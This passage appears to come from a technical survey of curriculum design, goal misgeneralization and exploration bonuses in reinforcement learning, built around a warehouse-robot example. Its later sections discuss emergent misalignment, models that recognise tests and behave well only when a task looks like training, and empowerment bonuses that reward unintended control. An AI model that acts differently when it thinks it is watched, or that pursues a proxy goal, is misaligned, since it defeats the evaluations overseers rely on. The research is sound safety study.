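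### Poor estimates of regret

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the usual scores identify levels a student can learn from. Their main test was JaxNav, a simulation in which wheeled robots navigate around obstacles using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly by how often the student solved them, from never to always, and compared the scores. Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with how much the student could still learn from a level, and only a slight one with how often the student already succeeded. Positive value loss did a little better but was so noisy that it often ranked mastered levels alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the student's value estimates, because a robot that sees so little of its surroundings cannot predict its return well.

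The replacement score uses success rates instead of value estimates. The program plays each random level repeatedly, measures the success rate *p*, and scores the level by its learnability, *p*(1 − *p*). The factor *p* is how often an attempt gives the student a success to imitate, and 1 − *p* is the room left for improvement. The table compares this score with the true regret for a solvable level where success earns 1 and failure earns 0.

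| Success rate | True regret, 1 − *p* | Learnability, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

A teacher with perfect knowledge of regret would choose the level that the student almost always fails. Learnability gives that level the same score as one the student has nearly mastered, and gives a level the student solves half the time a score more than five times as high. By default, the method scores 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and trains on an equal mix of kept levels and new random ones before scoring again.

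When several robots shared the space, the older regret methods did not beat domain randomization, and learnability sampling beat them all. With a single robot, every method had about the same average success rate. But learnability sampling was clearly ahead when Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 solvable levels and compared each student only on the levels where it did worst.

These results are evidence against the estimates more than against regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues also tried a teacher that scored levels by their failure rate, 1 − *p*, and drew only from solvable levels. It did as well as learnability sampling. The same score did badly when the teacher could draw any level, because impossible levels also have a failure rate of 100%. Learnability gives impossible levels a score of zero, but in this form it applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness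 in the environment. It also needs many extra attempts, which take little time in a fast simulator but might not elsewhere.

A teacher can also distort how often each condition occurs in training. Suppose one shift in ten is wet and the robot cannot tell which. If the teacher makes half the practice shifts wet, the student learns to drive at a moderate speed on every shift, although the fast policy X would earn more in the real warehouse. Designers who want minimax regret will accept this, but those who trust their estimate of one in ten will not. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* offers a correction, which Beukman and colleagues describe as training on imagined transitions that follow the real odds.

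### When the highest regret cannot fall

Even with perfect regret estimates, a teacher can keep choosing levels that teach the student nothing. In Beukman and colleagues' example, a T-shaped maze has its goal at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the two versions look identical from the junction. Choosing the correct arm earns 1 and choosing the wrong one earns −1. The student can only guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is always 1. The family also includes ordinary mazes, where success earns at most 0.9 and failure earns nothing, so regret never exceeds 0.9. A regret-seeking teacher will therefore keep presenting the T-mazes, even though the student has nothing more to learn from them. A student that guesses at the junction satisfies minimax regret equally well whether it fails every ordinary maze or solves them all. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret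 stagnation.

Their refinement applies the rule repeatedly:

1. Train the teacher and student until the largest regret stops falling.
2. Fix the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the teacher has been choosing.
3. Set those levels aside, and let a new teacher look for the largest regret among the rest. The student may change its behaviour only in situations that step 2 did not fix.
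4. Repeat until no levels remain.

In the example, the coin toss at the junction becomes permanent and training moves on to the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that the student keeps its minimax regret guarantee throughout, and that no round raises the largest regret among the levels not yet set aside. Their implementation, ReMiDi, only approximates the theory. It runs a small number of rounds, such as four, and each has a fixed length because it is hard to tell when a game has reached equilibrium.

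ReMiDi was tested on a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. Pulling the correct lever earns 1 and pulling any other earns −1. The teacher can hide the answer, which makes the rewards ten times as large. A student that has to guess then averages −9.7 when 10 was possible, a regret of 19.7 that practice cannot reduce. When the student can see the answer, its regret is at most 2. Robust level replay therefore trained its student almost entirely with the answer hidden, and that student did not learn to pull the correct lever even when it could see which one it was. ReMiDi's student always pulled the correct lever when it could see the answer, and did as well as the other student when the answer was hidden.

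In another test, the teacher could choose between walking tasks for a simulated robot and unanswerable guessing tasks. A four-legged "ant" trained with ReMiDi scored 257 at walking, compared with −50 under robust replay, and ReMiDi also scored higher with the other three robots. These comparisons included robust replay and worst-case training but not domain randomization, which might well have avoided stagnation by continuing to supply ordinary levels. Beukman and colleagues designed the tasks to contain regret that training cannot reduce, and they acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem on most earlier benchmarks. One reason is that inaccurate estimates of regret keep the teacher from repeatedly choosing levels with irreducible regret, so better estimates could make stagnation more common.

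Learnability sampling does not solve this problem. A student that turns left or right at random in the T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the maximum score of 0.25. The random levels in the training mixture would limit the damage.

### Newer estimates and how they compare with random levels

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps ACCEL's editing but changes how the program scores levels. It adds a term to positive value loss for how badly a learned model predicts the student's next observation, on the grounds that a student also falls short when it misunderstands how the environment works. It also gives a bonus to levels that seem to help the student with other levels. After the student trains on a level, the program measures how far the estimated difficulty of the next batch of levels has dropped, and credits the level with the average drop. This measure is crude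 because levels played at the same time share the credit.

They tested students on 12 unfamiliar mazes, with ten training runs per method. The table gives average success rates after 10,000 and 20,000 student updates, along with training times in hours.

| Method | 10,000 updates | 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 23% (5.8 h) | 41% (12.4 h) |
| Robust level replay | 45% (14.9 h) | 65% (31.8 h) |
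| ACCEL | 54% (12.9 h) | 60% (26.6 h) |
| TRACED | 66% (13.8 h) | Not reported |

TRACED beat domain randomization by 25 points with roughly equal training time. Its advantage over robust replay is mainly speed, and we don't know whether it would have stayed ahead with more training, because Cho and colleagues stopped at 10,000 updates after seeing a longer run become unstable. Domain randomization with 20,000 updates still did better on three of the simpler layouts, including a small corridor, where it succeeded 74% of the time and TRACED 49%. On rough terrain for a two-legged walker, TRACED completed 36% of attempts and domain randomization 6%. In JaxNav with several robots, TRACED performed about as well as learnability sampling. Cho and colleagues warn that the prediction term may become unreliable in environments with a lot of chance, where a model's errors don't necessarily mean that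 the student has anything to learn.

Mead and colleagues studied levels in which one rare feature matters a great deal by adding a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. In most random mazes the student can ignore both, because the door blocks every route to the goal in only a few. Their score, maximised negative advantage, is based on outcomes that are worse than the student predicted, rather than better. If the student sees the goal beyond a door and predicts a return of 0.7, then fails to find the key and lowers its prediction to 0.2, the drop of 0.5 counts towards the estimated regret. An overconfident student could give an impossible level a high score this way, so the program gives a score of zero to any level the student has never solved.

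They also revived the idea of a teacher that builds levels itself. PAIRED's teacher gets a single reward for a long series of choices, many of them about places the student never visits, so it is harder to learn which choices mattered. Their method, DEGen, has the teacher fill in each part of the maze only when the student is about to see it, and rewards the teacher as each part takes effect. The table shows average success rates on eight hand-designed test mazes, over eight training runs.

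| Method and score | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Key mazes, larger training levels (21 × 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | Not tested |
| Learnability sampling | 88% | 68% | Not tested |
| Level replay, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | Not tested |
| Level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | Not tested |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | Not tested |
| Level replay, negative advantage | 92% | 84% | 43% |
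| ACCEL, negative advantage | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| DEGen, negative advantage | 96% | 93% | 80% |

With the older scores, level replay did far worse on the key mazes than a teacher that chose levels at random. Changing only the score raised replay's result from 3% to 84%, a much bigger difference than that between replay and DEGen at that size. DEGen's advantage over replay appears when the training levels are larger and random search rarely finds a maze that needs the key. DEGen takes about four times as long to train as replay. Nobody ran domain randomization on the larger mazes, so DEGen's margin over random levels there is unknown.

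No score was best in every environment. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, ACCEL did better with maximum Monte Carlo than with negative advantage and succeeded in about half of its attempts at 20 test puzzles. Domain randomization solved none. Most random Sokoban puzzles are useless for practice because a single unreachable box makes a puzzle impossible.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how much the share of solvable levels matters. Its method, ATLAS, chooses an instruction as well as a level, for example "go to a ball, then go to a red square". ATLAS represents each instruction as a small diagram of steps that a program can edit and check, whereas other projects have language models write new tasks as code. When the generator drew instructions and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Often the level lacked an object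 that the instruction mentioned. Agents trained with domain randomization then learned almost nothing. Robust replay and ACCEL gradually filled their buffers with solvable pairs and did well. ACCEL did well even when its generator supplied only single rooms with one object and one-step instructions, so that all the complexity came from its edits.

The researchers then changed the generator so that instructions could mention only objects present in the level, which raised the share of solvable levels to 83.4%. Domain randomization now succeeded on about 91.6% of the test problems and matched the regret-based methods, which had gained only one to three points from the change. This fairly simple improvement to the generator gave domain randomization most of the benefit that the teacher had provided.

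The warehouse designers could run a similar check before they build a teacher, by drawing a few thousand random levels and measuring how often a partly trained robot succeeds in each. If it succeeds some of the time in many of them, random levels may be enough for good average performance. A teacher is more likely to be worth building if most levels are impossible, if an important hazard almost never appears, or if the designers care mainly about the robot's worst shifts.

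## Preventing the agent from learning the wrong goal

A warehouse robot in unfamiliar conditions may skid into a shelf, or it may drive well but go to the wrong place. Suppose nearly every box in the simulator is labeled for bay 1. A robot that learns to take every box to bay 1 then gets almost as much reward in training as one that learns to read the labels. When a new client arrives and most boxes are labeled for other bays, the robot that never learned to read labels still drives quickly and safely, but it keeps delivering to bay 1.

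The robot's behaviour is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal, here "take the box to bay 1". The reward is correctly specified, since the robot is rewarded only for taking the box to the labelled bay, and its score drops sharply when the labels change. An agent that exploits a loophole in a badly written reward, by contrast, keeps scoring well.

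### Agents that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, dodges monsters and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

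The agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. When it was allowed to pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet its value estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to that estimate. The agent's policy and its value estimate had learned different proxies for the coin.

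In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped it earn reward. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it then spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Langosco and colleagues expect proxy goals like collecting keys to be common because they are often easier to learn than the intended goal and bring reward sooner.

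It isn't always clear which goal is the wrong one. In one experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. That is a failure only if the designers cared about shape, and the agent couldn't have learned from its training whether they did.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, added examples from other kinds of training. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even though it lost reward by doing so.

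An agent with the wrong goal needs a different remedy from one that lacks skill. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased estimate of reward. Improving the model would normally help the agent generalize, but here it makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal, just as a better map would help a warehouse agent deliver boxes to the wrong bay sooner.

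More variety in training does not necessarily teach the agent the right goal. CoinRun's training levels differed widely in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often.

### Two theorems about rare levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ask which training objectives rule out a proxy goal when such levels are rare. They start by sorting levels:

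- A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A box labelled for bay 1 gives such a level.
- A level is ***C*-distinguishing** if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best return for the true goal. A box labelled for bay 4 gives such a level. If a correct delivery earns 1 and any other earns 0, the robot that drives to bay 1 falls short by 1, so the level qualifies for any *C* below 1.

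In training, a share α of the levels are *C*-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger share β are, and all the other levels are non-distinguishing. The designers don't need to know what the proxy goal is.

The first theorem concerns the expected-value objective. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, then at least one policy meets this standard in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where its true return is more than β*C* below the best possible.

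The proof constructs the policy by having it pursue the proxy goal in every level. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, suppose α is 0.5% and ε is 0.01. The robot that always drives to bay 1 averages 0.995, while the best possible average is 1. The shortfall of 0.005 is less than ε, so training may stop there. If the new client's arrival raises the share of other labels to 80%, the robot's average drops to 0.2.

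This shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not that it will happen. Many policies, including the one that reads labels, are within 0.01 of the best, and the one training finds depends on the network and the algorithm.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. Suppose that training finds a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. Then its average true return in deployment is within ε of the best, whatever α and β are. Writing Λ for the distribution of levels in deployment,

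$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)\big] \;\le\; \max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) \;\le\; \min_{\pi'}\max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi') + \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because an average cannot exceed a maximum, and the second is the assumption about training. The last step holds because, in the theorem, the policy can see which level it is in. One policy could then act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. The robot that always drives to bay 1 has a regret of 1 when the label names bay 4, which is a hundred times the permitted 0.01. Such labels appear only once in 200 levels, but the maximum regret does not depend on how often they appear.

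Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best under every possible mix of levels has a largest regret of at most ε. Other training methods might happen to find such a policy, but designers who want protection against every shift are in effect asking for minimax regret.

Both theorems use the same ε, but the second theorem's condition is much harder to meet. An average within 0.01 of the best allows a policy to fail one level in a hundred completely, while a largest regret within 0.01 of the best doesn't allow it to fail any. The second theorem therefore shows what designers would gain from solving the minimax regret problem, but not whether they can solve it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for an imperfect teacher by showing that if its levels come within δ of the largest regret available, the policy's shortfall is at most ε + δ. But if the teacher never finds a label for another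 bay, δ is 1 for the robot that ignores labels, and the bound is useless.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything about the level. For example, if the family includes the T-shaped mazes where the agent has to guess, the lowest achievable maximum regret is 1 instead of zero, and the bound guarantees nothing about ordinary mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest minimising regret in rounds, as Beukman and colleagues do.

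### Three mazes

To test the theory, they built three small maze games, two of which are close copies of earlier demonstrations.

| Game | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
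| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. When the share was below the value in the last column, agents trained with domain randomization still did well on the usual levels. On distinguishing levels, they went efficiently to the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys, so they had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal.

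The regret-based methods, robust level replay and ACCEL, still generalized correctly in most cases when distinguishing levels were rarer. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them did so with 1% of distinguishing levels, and some with fewer. They achieved this by training the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. ACCEL could also make slightly changed copies of these levels, but in the main experiments its edits could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one.

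The researchers ran each method with exact regret, which they could calculate because a program solved every maze, and with an estimate, the best return ever achieved in the level minus the agent's current average. With exact regret, ACCEL held up in all three games at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, the reported settings imply that the generator produced only about 15 distinguishing levels out of roughly 1.5 million in a run, so ACCEL must have made heavy use of very few examples.

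ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests when it used estimated regret. For example, an agent that hoards keys might usually open one chest out of three and never have opened more. Its estimated regret would be zero, although it could have earned about two points more. The estimate would be higher on an ordinary level with ten chests where the agent once opened three and usually opens two, so the teacher ranks that level higher. ACCEL then fills its buffer with variations on the wrong levels, which hurt its performance more than the faulty estimates hurt level replay.

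The exact shares in the table depend on details of the games. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's view of the maze had one layer showing the cheese and six identical layers showing the dish. The researchers added the extra dish layers to make the agent more likely to pursue the proxy. With a single layer for each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun is also specific to that game, so the warehouse designers can't assume that 2% of unusual labels will be enough.

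More training helped domain randomization a little, as the first theorem suggests, since longer training reduces ε. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% of distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per run, because their agents also play levels they don't train on, but that is much less time than training for seven times as long.

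Worst-case training did not work as a substitute. Its teacher filled about 80% of the buffer with mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, and the agents failed even on ordinary levels.

### When the teacher has nothing to find

The results depend on the reward being right in the rare levels, which designers are least likely to have thought about. If someone wrote the warehouse reward as "1 for reaching bay 1" because every box they looked at went there, a regret-seeking teacher would not favor the other labels, since the robot's regret on them would be zero. In Keys and Chests, an extra point for every key would have made hoarding keys correct. Designers who doubt their reward need methods that treat it as uncertain.

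Training must also be able to produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. When the generator produced no such levels, level replay failed, as domain randomization did. ACCEL still succeeded if its edits could move the cheese or change the number of keys, so success depends on which levels the generator and editor can build together, not on which ones the designers happened to sample. If they cannot build any level that separates the goals, the training data cannot determine which one the agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves that such training may result in goal misgeneralization.

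The teacher also has to recognise a distinguishing level, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that in complex environments the teacher can only estimate regret. The mazes were small enough to solve, but Keys and Chests still required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level. Mead and colleagues' newer estimate was much better at finding mazes that need a key, which is a similar problem, but their tests measured success at reaching the goal and did not give the agent a proxy goal it might pursue instead.

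For the warehouse, the designers could first try a simpler method that needs no teacher. They could list the features that always accompany success in the simulator, such as the bay, the aisle and the colour of the crates, and have the generator vary each one independently. This method addresses only the coincidences that somebody notices.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tries to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from the way it was trained, including the order of its training stages. The study covers more than 100 training pipelines, with over 250 unfamiliar environments for each. Reliable predictions would let designers look for a likely proxy goal before release, even if they could not remove it through training.

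### Asking an expert

An agent that may have learned the wrong goal could also stop and ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The researchers trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the end and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins and could hand over any single step to the expert. Asking carried no penalty, so the researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking.

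The first five methods had the agent ask for help when it seemed unsure which action to take. All five did better than never asking. But the agent rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had run past the coin.

Other methods asked the expert for help when a program detected something unusual in either the raw image or the agent's internal representation of it. These methods did better, especially with the internal representation. But asking at random moments did about as well as the best detector and significantly better than all the methods based on the agent's uncertainty. Random requests probably helped because they brought in the expert early, before the agent had passed the coin.

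To see how much better the decisions about when to ask could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two further systems directly on the test levels. Both did far better than the other methods. The system that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and mostly asked near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers conclude that the agent probably did not represent the coin at all. It didn't need to during training, since running right was enough.

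*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rule for when agents built on language models should ask for help. The agent should hand a decision to an expert if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. If the warehouse robot expects to lose 0.3 by acting, a supervisor would lose 0.05 and the interruption loses 0.1, the robot should ask. If the robot expects to lose 0.5 but the supervisor would lose 0.45, it should not ask, even though it is less sure of itself than in the first case. Asking is also most useful before the agent commits itself, which fits what happened at the far wall in CoinRun.

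The rule fails when the agent has the wrong goal. A robot that believes every box belongs in bay 1 expects to lose nothing by driving there, so it never asks. A more accurate estimate of its own driving skill would not change that. *Goal Misgeneralization* proposes that an agent keep several hypotheses about its goal and defer when they disagree. This would work for the robot if one of the hypotheses involved the label. In CoinRun, several copies of an agent that all overlooked the coin would agree, so they would run past it without deferring.

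Asking is still worth considering when developers cannot build distinguishing levels before deployment, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend. The CoinRun results suggest that the warehouse should not let the robot decide when to ask. A supervisor who checks a random sample of early deliveries would soon notice boxes for bay 4 piling up at bay 1.

### The same failure in language models

*Goal Misgeneralization* gives the example of a language model whose prompt contained sums with two unknown quantities, each followed by questions about the unknowns and then the answer. When given a sum with no unknowns, the model still asked a pointless question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was. In the prompt, questions had always come before the answer, much as the coin had always been at the end of the level when the CoinRun agent was trained.

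A more troubling version of goal misgeneralization appears after training on narrow tasks. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralization to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad material, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly across a surprisingly wide range of unrelated subjects.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models that fail in a controlled way. They put a label, A or B, in front of each multiple-choice question and trained a one-billion-parameter language model to imitate two characters equally often. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only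 correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but on the same questions labelled B it fell from 40% to zero because the model now always answered as Alice.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changed how often each existing character appeared, not what the characters did. In a simplified mathematical model, training drives the weight of every character that earns less than the maximum reward towards zero. If several characters earn the maximum, whichever starts with more weight increases its lead. So when the intended goal and a proxy earn the same reward in training, the outcome depends on which was more common beforehand. The first theorem leaves open which of the acceptable policies training will find, and this gives one concrete answer.

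Barzdukas and colleagues also trained a model on questions marked with a year. Training on 2025 questions improved its answers for 2025 but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 questions didn't improve its answers for 2027. If real models behaved like this, retraining on last year's work would never improve their performance on next year's. But the researchers put the failures in by hand and don't expect natural ones to look much like them. Their main experiment also used refusal as the bad behaviour, which is easier to notice than competent work towards the wrong goal.

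A regret-seeking teacher with access to both labels would have switched to B as soon as accuracy there fell. This would not work if the model responds to a feature that training cannot reproduce. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when a task looks like training, then a task it recognises as training cannot be a distinguishing level. The share α is zero however many such tasks the designers generate. To raise it, they would have to make training tasks that the model cannot tell from real work.

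## Rewarding exploration, and limiting its dangers

A level that the student never solves teaches it nothing, however the teacher chose it. Suppose the warehouse robot has to free a jammed gate. This takes ten steps in the right order, with four possible actions at each step, and the robot earns a reward only when the gate opens. Acting at random, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. Policy-gradient methods, the most common kind of training, adjust the network's weights in the direction

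$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

which makes actions more likely in proportion to the return *G* of the runs they appeared in. While every return is zero, the adjustment is zero too, and the policy stays as it was.

Small rewards nearby can make this worse. If the robot also earns 1 point for sweeping the floor by the gate and 100 for opening it, nearly all of its early reward comes from sweeping. Training makes it sweep more, which makes the lucky sequence even rarer. The objective is still correct because opening the gate has the highest return, but the robot has no data that show this.

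A Bayes-optimal agent would explore exactly as much as was worthwhile. Designers can rarely compute one, so they often add an exploration bonus $b_t$ to the reward instead:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \beta\, b_t.$$

The factor β weights the exploration bonus, and so sets how much reward the agent will give up to see something unfamiliar. If the bonus fades with experience, the agent ends up maximising the original reward; otherwise, the bonus remains part of its goal.

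### What a bonus can reward

The simplest exploration bonus is $b = 1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This works in a small maze, but a robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so every state counts as new. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues addressed this by fitting a probability model to past images and deriving a "pseudo-count" from it, which is higher for images that resemble many earlier ones.

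**Prediction error.** Here the agent trains a model *f* of what will happen next and earns a bonus for being wrong:

$$b = \lVert f(s_t,a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

The bonus sends the agent to places that it does not yet understand. It also sends the agent to places that nobody could predict.

**Learning progress.** To avoid that, designers can reward the agent for the drop in its prediction error, $b = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$, instead of the error itself. This drop is hard to measure because it is a small difference between two noisy numbers. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of WorldLLM, in which a language model keeps and revises written hypotheses about its environment. A bonus for learning progress did worse there than a bonus for prediction error, because the progress was hard to estimate. A learning-progress bonus may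 also lead an agent to abandon a skill that takes long practice before any progress appears.

**Random network distillation.** Yuri Burda and colleagues proposed this method in 2018. It uses a network *g* with random weights that never change, and trains a second network ĝ to copy its output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is

$$b = \lVert \hat g(s) - g(s) \rVert^2.$$

The copy matches *g* well on familiar states and poorly on unfamiliar ones. Since *g* always gives the same output for the same state, randomness in the environment doesn't directly create error. But an endless supply of new images can still look unfamiliar. The bonus can also run out at the entrance to a region before the agent has explored what lies beyond, leaving it no reason to go back.

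**Information gain.** This bonus measures how much the next observation *o* is expected to teach the agent about the unknown rules θ:

$$b = \mathcal{H}[o \mid a] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathcal{H}[o \mid \theta, a]\big].$$

The first term is how unpredictable the observation is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would remain if the agent knew the rules. The agent is rewarded only for the difference. Calculating it requires a belief about θ, which is as hard to maintain here as in Bayes-optimal planning. The bonus also rewards information whether or not it is useful, so a robot could spend a week learning the exact weight of every box in a warehouse where weight doesn't matter.

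**Empowerment.** This bonus rewards the agent for being where its actions make the most difference:

$$b = \max_{p(a)} I(a_t,\dots,a_{t+k-1};\, s_{t+k} \mid s_t),$$

where *I* is the information that the next *k* actions carry about the state they lead to. In a predictable world, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in *k* steps. A robot in a dead end with two reachable places has 1 bit of empowerment, and a robot at a junction with eight has 3. Empowerment is expensive to compute and gives no credit for using the options. It may also reward control that the designers never meant to give, since a robot that can open every door in the building has more options than one that stays in its aisle.

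### The noisy television

Suppose a room contains a television and a switch. Each press of the television's button shows one of two pictures at random. The switch always turns on the same one of two lamps, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent at first considers every possible bias of the television equally likely, and then sees the two pictures equally often. The following values are its prediction errors for the next press, measured as surprise in bits.

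| Presses so far | Television: average surprise | Television: information gain | Switch: average surprise | Switch: information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.279 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for surprise presses the switch at most once and then watches television forever. An agent rewarded for information gain tries the switch first, presses the television's button a few times to learn its odds, and then leaves. A reward for learning progress also falls to almost zero, because the prediction error stays at 1 bit. Count-based bonuses and random network distillation work if the television shows only two pictures, but may fail if it shows static that never repeats.

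If the calendar assistant received a bonus for prediction error, it would keep inviting a colleague who accepts and declines meetings unpredictably, just as an agent with the same bonus would keep watching a noisy television.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Craftax

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, cross ropes and avoid a skull before collecting the first key, and earns no points until then. DQN scored zero in 2015. Random network distillation averaged about 8,150 points in 2018, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player. A year later, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000. It kept an archive of the situations it had reached, picked a promising one, restored the game to that point, explored at random from there and added any new situations to the archive. It then trained a policy to imitate the best runs. The archive solved the problem of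 bonuses that run out at the entrance to a region, but the original version depended on restoring a saved game, which the calendar assistant cannot do.

*Craftax* (2024) introduced a harder test. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down through a dungeon, earning a reward the first time it unlocks each achievement in a run. According to the project's website, the methods of the time never unlocked an achievement in the two hardest of four classes when given a billion steps. PPO with memory barely improved when trained for ten times as long. These results made Craftax seem to require better exploration.

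In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) then used PPO to train a 14-million-parameter memory network for 20 billion steps. The network started without human examples and reached the dungeon's sixth level, with an average return of 162, or 71% of the maximum. Cornelisse describes the method as PPO with a memory network and doesn't mention an exploration bonus, although PPO programs often include a small one for varied actions. Doubling the steps can't fully explain the improvement, because training for ten billion steps had achieved so little in 2024.

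Craftax rewards progress along the way, unlike the jammed gate. Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes, and it unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements by chance and entered the dungeon in 0.4% of episodes. Once training makes one success routine, others become easier to reach. If the gate task gave a small reward for each of its ten steps, a robot acting at random would earn the first reward in one attempt out of four, and might need no bonus either.

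Rare achievements can still take a very long time to learn. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained PPO on an easier version of the game. After a billion steps, the agent made a stone pickaxe in 98.3% of episodes but ate a plant, which it first had to grow, in only 3.3%. The rate for eating a plant rose to 20.3% after ten billion steps and 52.8% after a hundred billion.

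Running more copies of the game at once may help. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO* reports that PPO with many more parallel environments, and other settings adjusted to match, kept improving in Kinetix, an open-ended physics domain, long after the earlier baseline had stalled at five billion steps. A larger batch also includes more rare successes. At the untrained network's rate, ten thousand Craftax episodes would include about forty visits to the dungeon, while a hundred would most likely include none.

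Other work suggests that encouraging exploration has some value when the budget is smaller. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) changed the objective to one based on retrying and added no bonus. After a billion steps in Craftax, its agent beat PPO without a bonus and was competitive with both PPO and random network distillation with bonuses. Random network distillation performed worse without an extra bonus for varied actions.

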